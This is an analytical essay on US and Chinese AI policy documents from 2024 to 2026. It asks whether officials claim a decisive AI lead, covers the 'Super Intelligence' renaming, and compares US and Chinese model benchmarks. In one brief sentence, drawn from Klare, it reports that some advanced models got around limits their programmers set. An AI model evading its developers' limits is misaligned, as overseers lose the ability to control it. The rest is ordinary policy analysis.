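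Sacks, the official most closely associated with the dominance policy, made the same connection in July 2026, eighteen months after Trump's order. A Chinese company had just released Kimi K3, a model that beat the best American systems on several benchmarks. Sacks called this "concerning" and warned that the United States could lose the race, while arguing for light regulation (Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026)).

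### Reception in the United States

Ball expected newspapers to call the Action Plan reckless and was surprised by how well it was received. The White House collected praise from industry in *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025). Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, liked the plan's clear mission "to win the AI race". The Business Roundtable, which represents large companies, mentioned permits and the workforce.

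Technology companies had helped create this language. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a newspaper advertisement in which Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". Companies that want fewer rules and more power plants have an obvious interest in the idea of a race. The idea could still be true, and The Hill reported that outside observers generally thought the administration was not exaggerating the race or the importance of winning it.

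The Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* objects to the "AI race" framing, which it traces to winner-takes-all capitalism and considers a poor fit for a technology that needs cooperation across cultures. This is a fair criticism of the Action Plan's introduction, but it applies less well to the export program, which will only work if foreign buyers get something they want.

Vivek Chilukuri of the think tank CNAS agreed in its *Noteworthy* (2025) that the United States should extend its lead, but he saw a tension between publicly calling for "dominance" and asking allies to build on American technology. Foreign governments were already nervous about depending on American cloud companies. If the United States says it wants to be unchallenged, ministers in countries such as France or India may decide to pay more for a system that Washington cannot switch off.

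Ball heard this fear when he traveled abroad after leaving the White House. People, especially in Europe, worried that the Americans would turn off the models if they got angry, and he assured them that nobody wanted to do that. In 2026, the administration imposed export controls on frontier models with about 90 minutes' notice. Ball estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the Plan's to-do list was done by then, but he thought the decision was very hard to reconcile with the aim of getting the whole world to use American AI.

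## Military dominance: US security documents of 2025 and 2026

In the Action Plan and related orders, "dominance" mostly referred to exports and market share. An official who believed that an AI lead would settle the contest with China would be more likely to say so in a document about war. The best places to look for that claim are five texts from the Trump administration: the National Security Strategy of late 2025, the National Defense Strategy and the Pentagon's AI strategy, both of January 2026, and an executive order and NSPM-11, both of June 2026.

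### The Pentagon's AI strategy

On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth sent Pentagon leaders a six-page AI strategy subtitled "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". The strategy uses the word "dominance" six times but never defines it (Department of War, 2026).

Hegseth's largest claim is that AI will "re-define the character of military affairs over the next decade". Military writers usually distinguish the character of war, which changes with weapons and tactics, from its nature, which they regard as constant. Radios and aircraft also redefined the character of war, and every major power soon had both. Ten years would also give China time to respond.

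Hegseth wrote that the United States already has a lead "in integrating this technology", which he dated to Trump's first term. This is a lead in using AI, which is different from having the best models. He listed the American strengths to build on: computing power, model development, entrepreneurs, capital markets, and data from two decades of military and intelligence operations. He wrote that no other military could replicate the data. China, which last fought a major war in 1979, has no comparable data. But much of the American data must come from fighting insurgents, and Hegseth did not explain how far it would help in a naval war in the Pacific.

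Hegseth expected the race to continue "for the foreseeable future", against an enemy that also has AI. The strategy sets up seven "pace-setting projects" to show what the department can do quickly. One of them, Swarm Forge, is meant to find ways to fight with and against AI. Another, Ender's Foundry, uses simulations to stay ahead of "AI-enabled adversaries". Hegseth also wanted software updates to reach the troops faster than the enemy can adapt.

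The word "decisive" appears once, where Hegseth tells managers to treat cycle time and adoption rates as "decisive variables". These are administrative measures of how long it takes to get a new tool to the troops and how many of them use it.

Hegseth also wanted vendors to deliver their newest models within 30 days of public release. In *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a briefing for contractors, the law firm Holland & Knight expects such rules to favor companies that can update their products quickly. Publicly released models are sold in much of the world, so some foreign customers would have them before the Pentagon did, and any US advantage would have to come from using them better.

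In the same passage on speed, Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue the goals people intend. If he meant that, he was accepting some danger from the Pentagon's own AI in return for speed, but he may only have meant that offices need not all agree before they act. Either way, he thought delay was the greater danger. Someone who expected AI to settle everything would think so too, but armies have often hurried new weapons into service without expecting them to end a rivalry.

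### NSPM-11 and the memorandum it replaced

In NSPM-11, Trump wrote of "overmatch", a military term for clear superiority over an opponent in some capability. He did not use the word "dominance", although it heads a section of the White House's *Fact Sheet* about the memorandum.

The 2026 memorandum also has a narrower subject than NSM-25. It covers AI in the "national security enterprise", which the White House defines as the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role.

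| Subject | NSM-25 (October 2024) | NSPM-11 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Lead the world in safe AI, use it for national security, and help govern it internationally | Get the best AI to soldiers and intelligence officers, and make sure it stays available |
| Rivals | "Strategic competitors", unnamed | "Adversaries and strategic competitors", also unnamed, who use AI with little regard for human oversight |
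| What a lead is for | Useful applications, economic growth, avoiding surprise | Protecting troops, sparing civilians, overmatch |
| Safeguards | Voluntary tests of frontier models by a civilian office; limits on government use | Tests by the security agencies; contracts that stop vendors from disabling a system; commanders answerable for lawful use |
| Speed of adoption | "Responsible speed" | "Without delay" |

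Trump used stronger adjectives than Biden did, but claimed less for AI. NSPM-11 mentions the economy only as something foreign AI might threaten, and sets no goal for international rules.

In the memorandum promising a decisive advantage over every adversary, he also acknowledged that the American public could have better AI than American intelligence officers. Agencies had 120 days to revise their purchasing rules to close this "capability gap". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) calls this a tacit admission that secrecy rules and slow procurement had left the armed forces behind.

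Much of NSPM-11 concerns the government's suppliers. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate assessments of it by Nguyen and Horowitz. Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, describes the United States as a large customer for technology it did not design and cannot replicate. This dependence had recently led to a dispute with Anthropic, which insisted in February 2026 that the Pentagon not use its AI model, Claude, in autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk".

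In NSPM-11, Trump told agencies to make sure that no company can switch off or secretly alter an AI system that troops depend on. He also told them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, with waivers of up to a year. These passages make sense if American companies hold the lead in AI and the government has only what they agree to sell it, because a supplier could then withdraw the military's advantage in a crisis.

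### Whether June 2026 brought more caution

Three days before NSPM-11, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order mentions "our global AI dominance" once, in a sentence about cybersecurity, and is mostly about defending American computers. Trump wrote that advanced AI makes the country stronger but also introduces "new national security considerations".

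Officials had 30 days to form a clearinghouse in which the government and companies would look for software flaws and coordinate repairs. They had 60 days to design the voluntary review of frontier models, in which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. Trump added that nothing in this section authorized a mandatory license for new models.

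Klare sees both June texts as a move to a "more cautious, custodial stance" and gives several reasons. Some advanced models had got around the limits their programmers set. The dispute with Anthropic had also alarmed officials. Then Anthropic revealed that a new model, Claude Mythos, was so good at finding flaws in software that attackers could use it to break into sensitive systems. The company and the government tried to restrict access, but experts soon concluded that other developers, some of them Chinese, had similar models or would have them before long.

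This last concern is relevant to how long a lead lasts. Klare quotes Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, who warned that Beijing might be closer to its own Mythos "than many U.S. policymakers hope". The order's 30-day deadlines are consistent with that worry, since a country that expected to stay far ahead could take longer to repair its software. But the deadlines could also reflect concern about criminals misusing American models, since the order directs prosecutors to pursue them.

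Other readers found NSPM-11 incautious. Small Wars Journal summarized it as a shift to "speed of adoption first". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which had sued the Commission, wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that Trump was paying "lip service" to civil liberties. But Horowitz, a former deputy assistant secretary of defense, saw "more continuity than change" since Biden.

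This disagreement comes partly from different baselines. Klare compares the June texts with Trump's earlier directives, which were less careful. In January, Hegseth had created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that could waive any requirement not set by statute, and he listed testing and certification among the possible obstacles. In June, Trump required AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and asked for standard ways to test them. Small Wars Journal compares NSPM-11 with NSM-25 and notes that Trump kept the language on accountability but dropped several layers of review before deployment.

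The effect on weapons depends on the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a directive that Trump told Hegseth to update. The 2023 version includes guidelines for making failures less likely and less harmful. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week after NSPM-11 to warn that a rapid update could compress testing or leave commanders less room for judgment over the use of force. Horowitz thought that an update made sense given the pace of technology, but that everything depended on its contents. Rocco reports in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation was more hopeful and welcomed the planned update. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that by December 2026 the Pentagon was also setting up an Autonomous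 Warfare Command.

### AI in the two general strategies

AI gets far less attention in the documents that set out American security policy as a whole. The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025), which came out in December, runs to 29 pages and names AI five times:

| Part of the strategy | Role of AI |
|---|---|
| Core interests abroad | American technology and standards, "particularly in AI, biotech, and quantum computing", should drive the world forward |
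| Energy | Cheap energy helps to maintain the American advantage in technologies "such as AI" |
| Asia | AI is one of the fields that "will decide the future of military power" |
| Asia | The Gulf states support "America's superior AI technology" |
| Middle East | AI is one of several industries that will attract investment |

The first mention of AI in the part on Asia is the strongest statement about AI and war in any of the five texts. It describes AI as a technology that will decide the future of military power, which is almost to call it decisive. But the same sentence lists quantum computing, autonomous systems and the energy to run them all, and military power is only part of the contest with China. The sentence appears under the heading "Economics: The Ultimate Stakes". The pages on deterring a war over Taiwan, where the military stakes are highest, do not mention AI.

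The 2025 National Security Strategy does not rank AI above its other main goals. It calls border security "the primary element of national security" and industrial strength "the highest priority of national economic policy". Energy dominance is "a top strategic priority", partly because it helps AI but also because it supports jobs, exports and military reach. The strategy also calls for the world's most modern nuclear deterrent. It describes the economy as the "bedrock" of America's global position and uses the same word for US alliances in the Indo-Pacific.

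Hegseth's covering memorandum for the Department of War's *2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026) is dated January 23, two weeks after the AI strategy. The defense strategy mentions AI in one sentence, as an example of new technology that could help American factories make more weapons. It mentions Greenland five times, and CSIS's *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers* counted 47 references to Trump.

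The defense strategy has four priorities, which CSIS reads as a ranking: defend the homeland, deter China, get allies to do more, and rebuild the arms industry. Hegseth called that industry "the ultimate foundation of our military strength". One paragraph covers nuclear forces and includes a promise that the United States will never be vulnerable to nuclear blackmail. Another covers Golden Dome, Trump's missile defense program. Neither paragraph mentions AI, let alone as a way to overcome a rival's nuclear weapons.

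Hegseth's AI strategy and defense strategy, both issued in January, share a slogan about replacing utopian idealism with hard-nosed realism. Yet the AI strategy describes AI as transforming warfare, while the defense strategy barely mentions it. Timing may explain some of the difference, since a draft of the defense strategy was reportedly circulating in September 2025. The documents' different purposes probably explain more. The AI strategy was meant to make Pentagon offices change how they buy and test software, and urgent language helps with that. The defense strategy also had to cover ships, missiles, borders and allies, which left less room for AI.

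Counting mentions has limits. CSIS reports that internal debates about China during trade talks with Beijing delayed both general strategies, and the drafters may have cut anything that sounded like a bid for supremacy. Congress also requires a classified defense strategy, and CSIS could not tell whether the administration had produced one. Both public texts came out before Mythos, so a strategy written in late 2026 might devote more space to AI.

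### Decisive in battle and decisive between states

Hegseth freely described military operations as "decisive", using the word in a military sense that does not require the enemy to be destroyed or the dispute to be settled. In the defense strategy, he called the American bombing of the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, "a short, sharp, and decisive campaign". By his account, it was decisive because the Houthis stopped shooting at American ships, though they continued to rule their part of Yemen. He also wrote that Trump had acted "decisively" against Iran's nuclear program, and a page later that Iran's leaders might try again to obtain a nuclear weapon.

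Trump's "decisive and enduring AI advantage" probably has the same sense, though it is the hardest phrase in these texts to read that way. Taken literally, a decisive, lasting advantage "against any and all adversaries" would come very close to a decisive lead.

But Trump's sentence begins with "Through these efforts", which refers to the steps he had just listed: buying AI faster, securing the supply chain, recruiting specialists and training troops. China can do all of these things too. Trump also wanted agencies to review their AI guidance every year because the technology is changing quickly. The advantage would therefore endure only if officials kept working at it, and he didn't mention a point at which they could stop.

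| Text | How far does the lead reach? | Does the race have an end? | Does the lead last? | Can other strengths offset it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Strategy | Military power, along with other technologies | No, competition is "over the long term" | Only with continued investment | Not discussed, but the economy, allies and nuclear forces all count separately |
| AI strategy | All of military affairs | No, the race continues "for the foreseeable future" | Only if the Pentagon moves faster than its rivals | Not discussed |
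| National Defense Strategy | Arms production | No, the aim is a balance of power | Not discussed | Not discussed, but allies, industry and nuclear forces come first |
| Executive Order 14409 | Mainly cybersecurity | Not discussed | Not discussed | Not discussed |
| NSPM-11 | War and intelligence | Not discussed | "Enduring", with yearly reviews | Not discussed |

None of the five texts gives strong answers to all four questions. NSPM-11 comes closest on permanence, but its claim covers war and intelligence, not the economy, which the National Security Strategy calls the ultimate stakes in Asia.

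In the part of the AI strategy that Hegseth made public, his specific proposals concern simulations, data catalogs, hiring and software updates, and they do not describe how AI would defeat China. They therefore give little support to the stronger reading, even if specialists wrote the most belligerent texts on AI and understand the technology better than the drafters of a general strategy.

The two general strategies describe the outcome the administration wanted. In the National Security Strategy, the White House rejected "the ill-fated concept of global domination" for the United States and promised to prevent others from achieving it. In the defense strategy, the Department of War said its goal was "not to dominate China". It sought a balance of power and a "decent peace", on terms favorable to Americans that China could also "accept and live under". Governments have reason to sound moderate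 about their rivals, especially during trade talks, but a peace of this kind would leave China armed and independent, with its own AI.

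## AGI and "Super Intelligence" in official texts

The argument that a lead in AI would be decisive usually starts from AGI or superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). An official who believed a lead would be decisive would find it hard to explain why without mentioning such systems, but few official texts mention them. The Action Plan mentions neither, even though its main drafter, Dean Ball, thought officials would soon take AGI more seriously.

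### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The most explicit American text is a recommendation to Congress from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC). In November 2024 the USCC urged Congress to fund a program like the Manhattan Project that would be dedicated to "racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". The USCC listed this first among its key recommendations for the year.

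The commissioners defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and added that these "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The two parts of this definition do not match. Most researchers use AGI to mean a system as good as people in every field, whereas one that beats the best physicist at physics and the best general at planning a campaign is much closer to superintelligence. A country with the first kind of system would gain something like a huge supply of capable staff. A rival could partly compensate for that by employing more people, but would find it much harder to compensate for the second kind.

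As practical steps, the USCC wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wanted the Secretary of Defense to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority for defense orders, which requires suppliers to fill them before others.

The USCC can only advise, like the Commission on AI of 2019–2021. Congress created it in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China, and party leaders in both chambers choose its 12 members. In the year after the proposal, Congress did not set up the program.

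The recommendation does not explain how AGI would change the contest with China. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change "can often cause shifts in the global balance of power". This is a fairly mild claim, because such shifts can be reversed. The comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests a bigger change, but the US nuclear monopoly that resulted from the project lasted only four years.

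Helberg also told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely went through the USCC's report and objected that it did not support this claim. The objection is serious because if China was not racing, a race could not justify a crash program, and an American program might prompt China to start racing.

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's goal was AGI. A defender of the USCC could cite this to show that some Chinese companies were openly pursuing AGI. But Liang paid for the work with money from his own hedge fund, so the company's goal is poor evidence of a government program.

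A year later, Congress took a much smaller step on AGI. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, it directed the Pentagon to form a steering committee on the future of AI, whose subjects include technologies that might lead to AGI. Congress would presumably have asked for more if lawmakers had expected AGI to settle the contest within a few years.

### What Chinese officials mean by 通用人工智能

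The best official evidence for Helberg's claim dates from April 28, 2023, when state media reported after a Politburo meeting on the economy that China should attach importance to developing 通用人工智能 (AGI), create an environment for innovation and guard against risks. The Politburo had not used the term so prominently before.

The short sentence comes straight after one about electric cars, charging stations and the power grid. 通用 means "general-purpose", so the phrase can refer to AGI or simply to models that can do many different jobs, like the one behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT was five months old at the time, and Chinese companies were hurrying to copy it.

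The Beijing city government's measures of May 2023 support the more modest meaning of 通用人工智能. The term is in their title, but they cover computing power, training data, large language models, and uses in medicine, finance and government services. None of these requires a machine that matches people at most intellectual tasks. Later that year, Anhui province published a three-year plan with the same term in its title.

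China also had an advocate of a bomb-style program, Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing and belongs to the country's political advisory body. In March 2023 he proposed giving AGI the same status as "two bombs, one satellite", the Mao-era effort to build nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite. The Politburo's sentence the following month did not repeat the comparison.

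Xinhua's report of the 2025 study session did not mention AGI, and the AI+ opinions set no target for how capable AI should become. Chinese leaders may discuss AGI more in private, as Paul Triolo suspected. In public, they have mostly treated it as a promising industry and have not claimed that the first country to build it would gain a permanent advantage.

### The Genesis Mission

Like the USCC in its advice a year earlier, Trump drew a comparison with the Manhattan Project when he launched the Genesis Mission through Executive Order 14363 on November 24, 2025. The order's full text, reprinted in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order: Launching the Genesis Mission*, never mentions AGI or superintelligence.

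| | USCC recommendation | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Acquire AGI | Use AI to speed up scientific discovery |
| Force | Advice to Congress | Binding on agencies |
| Who does the work | Leading AI, cloud and data center companies | The Energy Department and its laboratories, with companies and universities |
| Money | New multiyear contracts | Whatever Congress appropriates |
| First result due | None specified | A working demonstration on at least one scientific problem within 270 days |

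Trump called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". He said the project was instrumental to victory in the Second World War and helped lay the foundation for the Energy Department and its laboratories. Those laboratories are running the Genesis Mission, so the comparison partly refers to their own history.

The two efforts have little else in common. The Manhattan Project had one product, while the newer effort spans fields including manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy and chips. The Secretary of Energy had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges in these fields, and the department is to review the list every year. It is also to build a platform that combines supercomputers with the government's scientific data. Officials are also supposed to look for opportunities to collaborate with other countries.

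In the order, Trump used familiar language about competition, writing that America is "in a race for global technology dominance" in developing AI, which he called "an important frontier of scientific discovery and economic growth". Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the mission would ensure that America is "the global leader in artificial intelligence", according to CIO Dive.

Some passages come close to the reasoning behind a decisive lead. Trump wanted AI agents that "test new hypotheses, automate research workflows, and accelerate scientific breakthroughs", and he expected the mission to bring "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization". If AI speeds up science and science speeds up AI, the leader's advantage could grow by itself. The order promises to raise productivity, get more out of public research money and further American "technological dominance and global strategic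 leadership", but it does not go on to claim that rivals would fall too far behind to recover. A country can add to the gains it promises year after year, with no point at which the other side has lost.

### The order that renamed AI

Superintelligence entered official American language on September 29, 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence".

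According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, Trump proposed the name at the United Nations only a week before ordering the change, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes went to the first. The order cites no other consultation. In its fact sheet, the White House added that the old name implied the tools merely copy human thinking.

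The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that agencies must use the new term in letters, websites, reports and policy documents as far as the law permits. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old term. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary standards for AI, soon announced that it was updating its communications.

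The order borrows its definition of super intelligence from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. That law, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, defines AI as a machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" to meet objectives set by people. An email spam filter easily fits this definition, so it is now a form of super intelligence in official American usage.

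Trump also gave Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, 60 days to propose legislative language defining super intelligence, including possible changes to the existing definition of AI. The deadline was November 28, 2026. No public report of a proposal had appeared by early December, although Kratsios could have submitted one privately. Wiley expected him to build on his September 23 speech to the UN Security Council, in which he talked about economic growth, scientific discovery and national competitiveness, and argued against new international bodies that might hold back innovation. A definition based on that speech would probably stay broad.

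### Whether the new name changes the claim

The administration also rewrote its website. According to *President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan*, the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in super intelligence". A reader who knows Bostrom's book could easily take this to mean that Washington is racing to build a machine that would let it prevail over everyone else, a claim that appears in no earlier document.

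The case against that reading is strong. The sentence repeats the opening of the 2025 Action Plan, replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The next sentence repeats the Plan's promise about the largest ecosystem, now called an "SI ecosystem", so the goal is still the size of an industry. The page also still advertises "AI Education" and a "Presidential AI Challenge". Trump's January 2025 order on dominance, as printed in the Federal Register, defined AI with the same statutory definition now used for super intelligence. If the definition and the surrounding argument are the same, the sentence should be read as making the same claim.

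The circumstances also suggest that the name was meant more for Americans worried about AI than for Beijing. Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) quotes Politico's description of the order as an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development".

If so, it was an odd choice. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, calls the phrase "an existing term of art", and Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) points out that it already described hypothetical machines better than people at a broad range of tasks. Campaigners also use the word for the technology they want to stop. Six days before Trump signed the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*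 (2026). They meant one type of AI, so a federal official describing their proposal in the new vocabulary would have to explain that it did not cover other AI, such as spam filters.

One argument that the name does change something is that most readers of a government website will not check the definition in title 15 of the US Code, and a foreign planner who does may still wonder why Washington chose this word. Mei Yang (2026), in *从“人工智能”到“超级智能”*, a commentary published in China, read the change as a signal that the United States was moving AI from industrial policy into national strategic competition. As further evidence, he cited the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force that Trump created on October 4. According to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, the director of national intelligence leads it, and its members include the Vice President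 and the Treasury Secretary.

Mei wrote as a commentator, and part of his argument does not fit the order. He thought the new term separated today's AI industry, which Washington wants to grow, from the risks of more advanced systems, which it could regulate later. Trump gave both the same name. But Mei found the new name significant even though he knew the legal definition had not changed, and other Chinese readers may find it significant too. If Katzke and Futerman are right that fear of a decisive American lead could provoke an attack, careless wording carries some risk even when nobody in Washington means it literally.

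A future definition could also change the meaning of existing texts. If Congress defined super intelligence as AI that surpasses people in every field, the sentence about a race for dominance would become a far larger claim with no change in wording. For now, Dickey's *AI by any other name?* advises organizations to prepare for two vocabularies that may refer to the same systems in some settings and not in others. The summary line above the article spells the term as one word, "superintelligence", which is how researchers write the older term.

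On balance, the renaming has left the administration's official claims about the value of an AI lead unchanged, but it has made later documents harder to interpret because American officials no longer have a separate word for AI beyond human ability. Until September 2026, a mention of superintelligence in a White House text would have been strong evidence that its drafters had a decisive technology in mind. The word now appears in routine correspondence, so readers have to look for an explanation of what the technology would do.

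The Chinese government had to respond before Trump signed the order because American officials had already used the new term in their account of Xi's state visit that month. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson said on September 26 that China "respects their choice of the term", according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The spokesperson added that the parties could seek consensus as AI continued to advance.

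Beijing did not adopt the new name. In the Chinese text carried by the financial news site Wallstreetcn, the spokesperson uses 人工智能, the ordinary word for AI, three times and never uses 超级智能 ("super intelligence"). The spokesperson says China respects the American 提法, or way of putting it. The two governments had just agreed to hold talks on the technology, which Hong Kong China News Agency described as a dialogue on 人工智能. They could use different names for the talks because both names have so far referred to the same technology.

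## What counts as AI leadership

Claiming to lead in AI requires choosing what to measure. One country might build the best models while another uses AI more widely at home or sells more of it abroad. The official documents use all of these measures, so two officials who both promise AI leadership may mean different things.

### The targets each government set

| Text | Measure | Target |
|---|---|---|
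| 2017 Plan | Size of the core AI industry | Over 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030 |
| 2017 Plan | Size of related industries | Over 1 trillion yuan by 2020, 5 trillion by 2025 and 10 trillion by 2030 |
| The Commission's final report (2021) | Talent, computing power and data | Win the competition for talent; give researchers more computing power and data |
| The Commission's final report (2021) | Advanced chips | At least two generations ahead of China |
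| NSM-25 (2024) | Talent | The world's most attractive destination |
| NSM-25 (2024) | Chips and computing facilities | The world's most sophisticated |
| NSM-25 (2024) | Global norms | American leadership in developing them |
| Action Plan (2025) | Models, ecosystem, adoption and standards | The most powerful systems, the largest ecosystem, faster adoption and American standards worldwide |
| AI+ opinions (2025) | Use of smart devices and AI agents | Over 70 percent by 2027 and over 90 percent by 2030 |

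Chinese planners mostly set numerical targets with deadlines, while American drafters mostly set goals in superlatives, such as having the world's largest AI ecosystem. A country can meet a numerical target regardless of what others do, but whether its ecosystem is the largest also depends on its rivals.

However, meeting a target for industry size does not show which country is ahead. To meet the targets in China's State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), the core AI industry had to grow by about 22 percent a year from 2020 to 2025 and 20 percent a year from then to 2030. If the American industry grew faster, China could meet every target and still fall further behind. In January 2026 the industry ministry estimated that the core industry had passed 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025. By that estimate, China met its 2030 target five years early, while American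 companies still had the best models.

The AI+ percentages are harder to check. CSET's translation confirms both figures, but they cover "smart terminal devices and intelligent agents" together, and phones spread much more easily than software that does office work by itself. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* notes that the policy gives no guidance on how to measure "AI penetration". Reaching 90 percent may be easy if officials count people who own at least one smart device, but it would be very hard if they count companies that hand real work to AI agents.

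The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) organized its proposed technology strategy around four pillars: talent, innovation, protecting American advantages and "a favorable international AI order". Its chip target is the only one with a margin that an outsider could check.

Biden's officials looked mainly at what companies need to build AI. The White House suggested that the economic assessment ordered in NSM-25 cover chips, capital, skilled workers, computing power, electricity, and companies large enough to develop frontier models. It did not suggest counting the hospitals or factories that used AI.

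### Who was ahead in 2026

Most figures in the next table come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by a Stanford University institute, or from The Next Web's summary of it, *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). The index scores come from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reports the rankings for November 16–22 from Arena, where users choose between answers from two unnamed models. The download figures come from a 2025 study by researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

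| Measure | United States | China | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on the Artificial Analysis index, October 2026 | 58 | 46 | United States |
| Best Arena text score, November 2026 | 1,527 | 1,488 | United States, narrowly |
| Notable new models, 2025 | 50 | 30 | United States |
| Data centers | 5,427 | Less than a tenth as many | United States |
| Private investment in AI | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | United States |
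| Downloads of open-weight models, year to August 2025 | About 16% | About 17% | China, narrowly |
| AI patents | At most 30.3% of the world total | 69.7% | China |
| AI papers | A smaller share than China's | 23.2% of the world total | China |
| Industrial robot installations | — | Nine times the US rate | China |

American companies lead on the measures that depend most on money and computing power, and China leads in research output and robots. But the private investment figures leave out state money, such as the venture fund that the Nanjing development zone set up after the 2017 Plan. The data center count gives a small server building the same weight as a giant AI campus, and an industrial robot may contain very little AI.

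Counts of patents and papers measure volume more than quality. According to Stanford HAI, American AI patents still have more impact than Chinese ones. But 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024 came from China, up from 33 in 2021, so its lead in research reflects quality as well as quantity.

The American lead in computing also depends on TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes almost every leading AI chip, including those that Nvidia designs. NSM-25 called for the United States to keep "developing" the most sophisticated chips. American companies do design these chips, but Taiwan would rank first if leadership were measured by where they are made.

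The United States may already have passed the 80 percent market share that Sacks said would count as winning. According to Stanford HAI, Nvidia's chips account for over 60 percent of the world's AI computing, Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, and Huawei has a small but growing share.

The table has no row for adoption because which country leads depends on the source. Microsoft estimated that about 28 percent of working-age Americans used generative AI in the second half of 2025, against about 16 percent in China. But China's official internet registry counted about 600 million users at the end of that year, or 43 percent of the population. Microsoft relies partly on data from its own products, which probably misses many users of Chinese apps. The registry's surveys may include people who have tried a chatbot only once or twice.

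### A gap of 3 percent, 12 points or eight months

Estimates of the gap in model quality vary widely, even though quality seems the simplest thing to compare. The Next Web reported in April 2026 that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had shrunk to 2.7 percent. Bloomberg Intelligence's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) put it at 6 percent in June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, gave around 3 percent in October and also called this the lowest on record. These figures cannot all belong to one series, since 6 percent would not have been a record low after 2.7.

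A percentage gap can also be meaningless if it is based on Arena scores, because Arena uses Elo ratings, a system from chess in which only the difference between two scores matters. In November, the leading American model was 39 points ahead of the leading Chinese model, or 2.6 percent of the leader's score. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would reduce the gap to 1.5 percent without changing users' preferences. The standard Elo formula gives a more useful measure of the 39-point gap, predicting that users would prefer the American model's answer about 56 times in 100.

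That difference is small, but IT之家 cautions that Arena records what users like, not ability. Most people's everyday questions are easy for any good model. Harder tests and tests whose questions the developers have not seen separate the models more. In October, Artificial Analysis changed its index so that private test sets or held-out answers made up 60 percent of it. The gap between the best model and the best open-weight one, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, grew from 3 points to 12. Kimi had not become worse, and it had the best score of any model on one of the nine tests, which involves working in a computer's command line.

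In April, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the AI Safety Institute, found the same pattern. It concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI (2026)), although the model looked only about two months behind on the tests that DeepSeek had chosen to report. The model scored 96 or 97 percent on competition mathematics problems, where the best American models had almost no room to do better. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78.

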